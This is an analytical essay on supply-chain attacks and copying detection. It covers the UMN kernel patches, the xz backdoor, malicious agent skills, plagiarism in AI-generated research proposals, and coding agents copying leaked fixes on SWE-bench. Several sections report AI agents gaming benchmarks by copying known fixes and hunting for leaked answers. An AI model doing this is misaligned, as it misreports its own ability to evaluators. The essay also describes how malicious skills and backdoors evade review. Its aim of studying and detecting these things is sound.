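Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, replied that they were studying a process, not individuals. They said that whenever a maintainer approved a faulty patch, they immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a correct patch, so no faulty patch went further than email. They apologised for wasting the maintainers' time. They had not applied for ethics approval before the study, and their university's ethics board later decided that it was not human research.

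The IEEE S&P committee found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. Its members disagreed about whether the experiment was direct research on human subjects but agreed that it violated people's autonomy and did not follow established guidelines. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

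Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about how serious the offence was. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone in charge approves those tests and employees have usually accepted them as a condition of work. The second argument seems better to me, and it points to a practical solution. A project's leaders could approve a test without telling the individual reviewers.

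The kernel community's response showed that a contributor's affiliation is poor evidence of whether a patch is harmful. In April 2021 another University of Minnesota developer sent a faulty patch based on the results of an experimental tool, and kernel developers suspected a second deception. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the stable kernel maintainer, posted 190 changes to undo the university's earlier work. According to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, most of the suspect patches turned out to be acceptable, but 42 were still due for removal. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reported that developers had to re-review 435 contributions. The deliberately faulty patches had come from Gmail addresses, so a ban on university addresses would not have stopped them.

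Wu and Lu recommended verifying contributors' identities, but few projects have the records to do so. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a contribution. It also found 573,043 email addresses that an impostor could claim, which would let them take credit for other people's past work and so recycle a good record.

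### xz Utils

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan earned a good record by doing useful work for more than two years on xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. The first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, had little time and had spoken of long-term mental health problems. Several other people wrote to complain about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Most of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so these people were probably invented.

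By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the xz project's code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that could let whoever controlled it run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. The backdoor affected SSH, the standard program for remote logins, which used part of xz indirectly on those systems.

Reading the source code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. Most of it was inside binary test files, which a compression project legitimately needs and which people can't read the way they read code. The altered file that activated it was not in the public repository, only in the release archive, the packaged version that Linux distributions download. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra file, but release archives normally contain several files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer would have had to compare this one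 with its usual version to notice the change.

A trusted contributor can explain away signs of their own malicious change. On 4 March, Red Hat's systems began reporting memory errors in xz. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which the timeline calls an effective misdirection, and the people who had first seen the errors trusted this false explanation. Jia Tan then changed the backdoor to remove the errors.

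In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Microsoft engineer Andres Freund described how he found the backdoor in xz. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processing power on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the affected version of xz, instead of 0.299. He had also seen memory errors, and he investigated until he found the cause. In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier called the discovery pretty much accidental and said it came weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have incorporated the backdoor into their main systems.

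The xz backdoor was discovered through the program's behaviour rather than the contributor's. A valid signature would have shown only that the release came from Jia Tan, who by then was authorised to make releases.

### Reproducible builds and run-time monitoring

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets a byte-for-byte identical program. Several people can build the program independently and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, somebody's copy contains something that the agreed source and tools did not produce. Unlike a signed build record, this check doesn't depend on trusting one build platform. Projects first have to remove harmless differences, such as the time of the build.

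*Run-time monitoring* means watching a program while it runs, either in an isolated test environment or in normal use. A monitor can record which files the program opens, which servers it contacts and how long it takes. OSCAR, the system in *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks*, installs a package in an isolated container, loads it, calls its functions and records suspicious behaviour.

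The two methods would have missed different things.

| Case | Reproducible build | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaged apps | Misses a payload in the source that everyone builds from | Can find the payload if it acts during the test |
| Minnesota patches | Misses the bug, because every correct build contains it | Misses the bug unless a test creates the rare conditions that trigger it |
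| xz Utils | Misses the backdoor if everyone starts from the release archive | Found it through slow logins, although it stayed inactive in some test settings |
| postmark-mcp | Misses the added line if it is also in the declared source | Can find it if the test sends an email and checks all the recipients |

If one person had built xz from the repository and another from the release archive, the two programs could have differed, and someone might have asked why. The repository lacked the file that activated the backdoor, so Arch Linux excluded that file when it switched to building from the repository on 28 March 2024. Coincidentally, Jia Tan's second patch in 2021 had fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

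To monitor a program, the operator needs a clear idea of what it should do. An email tool has to contact mail servers, so a monitor that looked only for network connections would have found nothing strange in postmark-mcp. The operator can make monitoring easier by running two versions on the same task and looking for a change in behavior.

### Automated reviewers and agent skills

Similar attacks have since reached *agent skills*, packages of written instructions, scripts and settings that teach an AI agent to do a task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) analyses 157 confirmed malicious skills, which *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports came from a collection of 98,380. The share was much higher for a time in ClawHub, a public skill registry. *SKILLLITE* cites Cisco's figure of more than 800 malicious skills there, about 20% of the registry. These figures cover all malicious skills, including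 those that copied no legitimate content.

Malicious skills are so rare in the larger collection that if a scanner caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate skills, only one in eight of its alarms would be correct. In a registry where 20% of skills were malicious, about 96% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

Package registries have already faced this problem. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) cites an evaluation in which scanners for Python packages had false-alarm rates so high that registry administrators considered them unsuitable. LLM reviewers do not necessarily do better. In *MalGuard* (2025), a simple classifier came close to the precision of GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and was fast enough to check new packages as they arrived. The 2026 evaluation of LLMs on Python packages tested whether 13 models could recognise a malicious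 package and identify the specific signs. The second ability matters more for a cloned package, because without it a person must search thousands of legitimate lines to find out why the package was flagged.

Skills are also hard to review because the harm may come from several parts combined. *MalSkills* (2026) gives the example of a skill whose instructions request sensitive information, whose script can read files and whose settings specify an outside server. Each part could be innocent on its own, so a reviewer has to read them together, as with the kernel patches.

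The payload is often outside the skill itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607, or 86.3%, presented a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A reviewer who compared such a copy with the genuine skill would find the added installation instruction, and would then have to examine whatever it installs.

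A skill's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and gave them good reviews, and that one such skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious. According to the same paper, attackers can also take over a trusted skill's repository and send harmful updates to its existing users. Comparing every update with the previous version would at least show a registry which lines to examine.

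Attackers also recycle their own work, which helps defenders. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub and observed attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors. Once a reviewer has confirmed one copy, fingerprinting can find the others, regardless of the listed author.

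## Can copying be told apart from honest reuse?

A match with a known malicious skill is enough to reject a new skill, because the payload has no honest use. Most matches are less conclusive, because a source search would also find matches in honest work. Historians quote letters, lawyers start contracts from templates, programmers include open-source libraries, and most research papers build on earlier methods.

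Whether reuse is honest depends on what the submitter claims about the material and what the situation allows, and a similarity score measures neither. AI agents are good for testing whether a monitor can do better than such a score, because an operator can record what an agent reads and rerun the agent under different conditions.

### Experts who looked for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to search 50 AI-written research documents for copied ideas. Of these, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an idea-generating system by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had chosen to publish: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a program that writes whole papers.

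The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a significant part combined two or three earlier works without credit. A document that resembled existing methods but matched no particular papers got a 3. Gupta and Pruthi counted only 4s and 5s as plagiarism, which allowed for ordinary incremental research. They also emailed each supposed source's authors and adjusted the scores after hearing from them.

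Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check. Including six more whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. With only 50 documents, the 24% would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%, even if they were a random sample.

One of the four proposals from Si and colleagues described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Every part of its method matched part of a 2023 paper, but the components had new names. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The paper's authors confirmed the match.

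Expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' own study had not noticed the copying. They were asked to rate qualities such as novelty and feasibility in a shuffled mix of human and AI proposals, and had no particular reason to search for a source. A renamed method looks new to a reviewer who doesn't know the original paper. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism, which gave them a reason to check whether a method with an unfamiliar name already existed under another name.

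Suspicion can also produce false accusations. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi didn't give their experts any human-written proposals to examine with the same suspicion. Their results therefore show that copying was common in these documents, but not that AI systems copy more than people do.

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, argued that newer agents, which work in many steps, may plagiarise less. Six experts gave proposals from the two best systems an average of 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. These scores are weak evidence that the newer agents copy less, because the experts were rating novelty, like the reviewers who had missed the renamed method, and the researchers did not check for copying.

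### A built-in check that discarded 1%

The system that wrote the 36 proposals already had a plagiarism check. A language model searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for up to 100 related papers and selected the ten most similar. It then compared the proposal with each of them and discarded the proposal if any paper was substantially the same. The check removed only about 1% of proposals.

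To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When they gave a model both the copy and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rates fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude. The models therefore had more trouble finding the source than comparing it with the copy, a weakness that the PAN 2026 retrieval test also addressed. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they submitted.

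These are only catch rates, because every document in the test was a copy.

### Checks that reject honest ideas

False alarms are hard to measure for research ideas, because nobody may ever find out whether a rejected idea was new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* by using ideas that other researchers later published.

Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 papers from a 2025 AI conference and had it generate 3,000 ideas based on them. Another model looked for each idea's contributions in related papers from before and after March 2026. The researchers used 400 ideas for which the second model found at least one contribution in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. They treated these "later-realised" ideas as new, so rejecting one counted as a false alarm.

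The test of catch rates used 95 papers that had first appeared after March 2026. Claude rewrote each one as a proposal in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring, which produced 380 disguised copies. Each check could search a pool containing the source and up to 19 related papers.

Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks and their own, CLAIMNOV. Most of the existing checks came from AI research agents.

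| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Copies rejected with the source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' check | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

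ScholarEval's result depends heavily on the pass mark, which Liu and colleagues had to choose themselves. With the mark that worked best on this data, ScholarEval caught 359 copies but rejected 29.5% of the ideas that were later realised. CoI-Agent came close to CLAIMNOV, and the difference could be due to chance.

The third column shows whether a check recognises copying. Liu and colleagues removed the source from each pool and ran the checks again on the same proposals. The pool should then have held nothing that anticipated the proposal, so a check that had relied on the source should have let it pass. Si and colleagues' check still rejected 359 of the 380, which shows that it had caught every copy by rejecting nearly everything.

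A check of this kind discarded only about 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's account. That check used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and searched Semantic Scholar, whereas Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and supplied a pool of closely related papers. Liu and colleagues didn't investigate the difference, but either change could have made the check stricter. An operator who changes a check's model or the collection it compares against should measure its error rates again.

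### Judging a proposal claim by claim

CLAIMNOV treats a proposal as a set of separate claims, some of which may be old. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the proposal's main contributions, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result.
2. The program uses embeddings to find the most similar claims with the same label in earlier papers.
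3. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. A stronger model reads the claims, matches and ratings. It rejects the proposal only if one earlier paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach, and it names that paper.

The program also calculates a novelty score. It converts each rating *r* into *e* = (*r* − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and sorts these values from highest to lowest. The coverage of a claim is a weighted average in which each value counts half as much as the one before:

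coverage = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

If the three closest earlier claims have ratings of 5, 3 and 2, their values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Coverage is 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75, so the claim's novelty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The claim appears one-quarter new, even though an earlier paper covers it completely, because the other two earlier claims are less similar.

The score for a whole proposal has the same problem. One heavily disguised copy scored 0.52 for novelty, although the source covered three of its four claims at level 4. Liu and colleagues found no good threshold for the score, so they left the decision to a model that receives the matches between papers and claims. That model rejected the copy and named its source, but it accepted the copy when they removed the source.

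Another rule rejected any proposal whose central claim an earlier paper had established. It caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. A proposal can use an established idea in its central claim and still add something new.

Two further tests used proposals that were only partly new. In the first, Liu and colleagues chose conference submissions where a reviewer had said that earlier work already contained one of the contributions, and rewrote them as proposals. The conference had still accepted 62 of these papers. CLAIMNOV rejected 3% of these 62, compared with 10% for CoI-Agent and 81% for Si and colleagues' check.

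The second test used 100 ideas that were later realised, with one contribution from an earlier paper inserted into each. CLAIMNOV accepted 91 of these hybrids, CoI-Agent accepted 76, and Si and colleagues' check accepted none.

### Small pools and accidental duplicates

CLAIMNOV's 97% catch rate came from pools of at most 20 papers that always included the source. When Liu and colleagues repeated part of the test with about 200 papers in each pool, the number of the most heavily disguised copies caught fell from 35 to 28 out of 40. A real search covers far more papers and may not include the source.

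CLAIMNOV did much worse on unplanned duplicates. Liu and colleagues also tested it on 407 of the 3,000 generated ideas that a language model had matched to an earlier paper. CLAIMNOV rejected only 72 of them, or 18%. Some of the matches were probably wrong, but when people checked a sample of 15 such ideas, they judged that nine had been done before. A version of CLAIMNOV that searched fewer claims rejected only one of those nine.

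The later-realised ideas were also not all clearly new. People who checked 45 of them against earlier papers considered only 28 new, and Liu and colleagues estimated from this that about 60% of the full set was new. CLAIMNOV rejected two of the 28, but these numbers are too small to give a reliable false-alarm rate. The same model generated the ideas, wrote the disguised copies and made the final decisions, so the results may not hold for proposals written by other models or by people.

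### How many rejections would be correct

Even if CLAIMNOV's main results held in practice, the share of its rejections that are correct would depend on how common copying is. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 proposals and 1% are copies. CLAIMNOV would reject about 97 of the 100 copies (367/380) and about 149 of the 9,900 honest proposals (1.5%), so only about 39% of its rejections would be correct.

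If 24% are copies, as Gupta and Pruthi found in their sample, about 95% are correct.

| Check and share of copies | Copies rejected | Honest proposals rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIMNOV, 1% | 97 | 149 | 39% |
| CLAIMNOV, 24% | 2,318 | 114 | 95% |
| Si and colleagues' check, 1% | 100 | 9,504 | 1% |
| Si and colleagues' check, 24% | 2,400 | 7,296 | 25% |

When 24% of proposals are copies, Si and colleagues' check is right about 25% of the time, barely better than rejecting proposals at random.

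The figures for CLAIMNOV also assume that real copies resemble the planted ones. If CLAIMNOV caught only 18% of copies, as it did with the accidental duplicates, 11% of its rejections would be correct at the lower rate of copying and 79% at the higher one. It would also miss almost 2,000 copies at the higher rate. An operator who doesn't know how common copying is should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to ask a person to compare the two documents.

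### Genuine fixes from a later version

SWE-bench, a test for coding agents, uses real bugs from open-source projects. The agent receives a project as it was before someone fixed the bug, along with a description of the problem. Its answer counts as correct if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests.

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, discovered that agents were finding information about later versions of the projects. Each project came with a record of its changes, and some records contained changes made after the bug report, including the real fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the same leak later occurred in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

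A fix copied from this record can be excellent, since the project's own developers wrote it and it passes the tests. In ordinary work, a programmer who found a bug already fixed in a newer version would usually be right to use that fix. Copying it was cheating here only because the evaluation was supposed to measure whether the agent could repair the bug without seeing the answer.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in agent evaluations by what the evaluator intended to measure. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking a written rule or understanding that it has done anything wrong. This definition suits a benchmark, because a copied answer spoils the measurement whatever the reason for copying, but it would be a poor basis for punishing a person, who may have misunderstood the rules.

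CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI systems, had language models search its own test records for cheating. In those records, Claude Opus 4 looked at later code changes in some runs but never at the actual fix, and OpenAI's o3 used newer code from the internet in two of 498 tasks.

The problem was much larger in a 2026 analysis by a company that makes coding agents. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reported on 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An automated auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions were copied from the known fix, usually found on the public web. After the company blocked access to the repositories' later history and most of the internet, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

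Only about 16% of the original successes disappeared, much less than the share of copied solutions, so the model could probably have solved many of the tasks in which it copied. Evidence of copying shows how an agent got its answer, but doesn't prove that it needed to copy.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison for eight models on another version of the benchmark, removing only the later history. No model scored higher afterwards, and the largest drop was 8.0 percentage points. Like Liu and colleagues' test with the source removed, this comparison can reveal reliance on a source without anyone interpreting the agent's motives.

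Researchers disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to browse a project's history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a strict rule that fails a successful run if the agent used either of two common commands for reading that history. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts routine browsing as honest, even when it happens to reveal later changes, because programmers do it all the time. The strict rule is easier to enforce but will fail some agents that read the history only to understand the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* avoids the problem by removing all history after the bug report before the agent starts.

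### Intent and unwitting reproduction

To deceive a reader about a copied idea, an author has to know that it isn't new and let the reader believe that it is. A language model may instead reproduce a method from its training without any record of its source. The text can be the same in both cases.

Gupta and Pruthi suggested that renaming the parts of an existing method might be interpreted as adversarial behaviour, but it could also happen without anyone trying to hide the method's origin. The system that wrote their proposals generated hundreds of ideas per topic and ran a tournament to select the best, and a reworded version of a good published method could do well in such a tournament.

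A record of which sources the agent opened is more informative than the wording of its output. If the agent read a paper, used its method, changed the names and did not cite it, that is strong evidence of concealment. If the agent never had access to the paper while working, it may have remembered the method from training or arrived at it independently.

Dates can sometimes show whether an idea was copied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January 2026. Researchers published contributions similar to some of the model's ideas in papers that first appeared after March, so the model could not have learned those ideas from the papers.

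When the agent had several papers in its context, researchers can test which ones influenced its output. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models eight papers and had them generate research ideas. They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the finished idea. A large change suggests that the removed paper influenced the idea.

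They divided each idea into its motivation, core idea, approach and plan for testing. In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts. But a paper can influence an idea without being copied. The method also favoured the paper that the model saw first, and it needs access to the model's word probabilities. It works by removing papers from the prompt, so it can't identify a source that the model remembers from training.

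An agent's behaviour can also reveal what it was trying to do. Gui gave coding models 20 difficult tasks with no later history and no internet access, so there was no answer to find. Nearly all the models still searched for one, particularly on the harder tasks. One model's reasoning included the line "Let me try another approach to get the answer". A monitor that read only the finished work would have missed these attempts, because the models eventually had to work out their own solutions.

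This is good evidence that the models were looking for an existing answer, but weaker evidence that they meant to deceive anyone. Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers had leaked, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The behaviour also depends on the setting. Gui found no clear attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, which often copied fixes in Jain's analysis. Jain noted that instructions to keep working without stopping led to more attempts.

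Asking a model for its source is not a reliable test either. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to identify the disguised papers from memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 1.3% of them and GPT-4o recognised 32.7%, even though GPT-4o had written the disguises. A model that fails to name a source may be unable to recognise it.

Even genuine recall can be acceptable in one setting and a problem in another. Gui counts a remembered fix as honest work because the model knew it before the task began. The security company Endor Labs agrees that recall can be fine in ordinary programming, but says it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar code.

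### Making reuse honest

Disclosure often removes the need to guess at motives. If a proposal cites the paper its method came from, a reviewer can judge what the proposal adds. If an agent reports that it copied a fix from a newer version, its operator can accept the fix for ordinary work but exclude it from a test of problem-solving.

Mathematicians have had to develop this practice for the hundreds of open problems Paul Erdős left. Thomas Bloom's website lists them, but "open" there may only mean that nobody has yet found a published solution. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported using the model to find existing work on these problems. They presented the results as discoveries in the literature, which made them useful without any claim to a new proof.

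*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes records that sort AI results into three categories: those that build on known literature, those for which someone later found comparable work, and those for which nobody has found any. In one project, an AI system addressed 13 problems, but eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already. A result can change category when somebody finds an older paper, without anyone accusing the AI system's operators of dishonesty.

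A claim of novelty can be modest. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports a proof by an AI system and says that a volunteer then searched for an earlier solution and found none. The paper acknowledges that one might still exist and claims only that nobody had found it by the date of writing. Related work was later added to put the proof in context.

AI systems can't always provide good citations by themselves. When Gupta and Pruthi asked older language models to include references in their proposals, the models typically listed a few well-known papers. An operator doesn't have to depend on a model's memory, because the software that runs an agent can record every paper and file the agent opens and attach the list to the result. The list would still miss anything the model remembered from training.

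A novelty check can help with the missing sources if it can identify earlier work without rejecting the proposal. In Liu and colleagues' hybrid test, CLAIMNOV's own ranking put the borrowed paper first for only 25 of the 100 proposals, while a simple BM25 search did so for 74. When the test used CLAIMNOV to decide whether a proposal passed and BM25 to identify its source, 67 proposals passed with the correct paper named. The operator could then ask the submitter to cite the paper and explain what is new.

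Asking submitters to disclose any reused material gives honest ones a chance to correct an omission. The answers may also help reveal intent, since someone who denies a clear match or repeatedly leaves out the same source is harder to excuse than someone who adds the citation. But disclosure can't make old work meet a requirement for new work. A student who copies an essay and credits its author isn't deceiving the teacher but still hasn't done the assignment.
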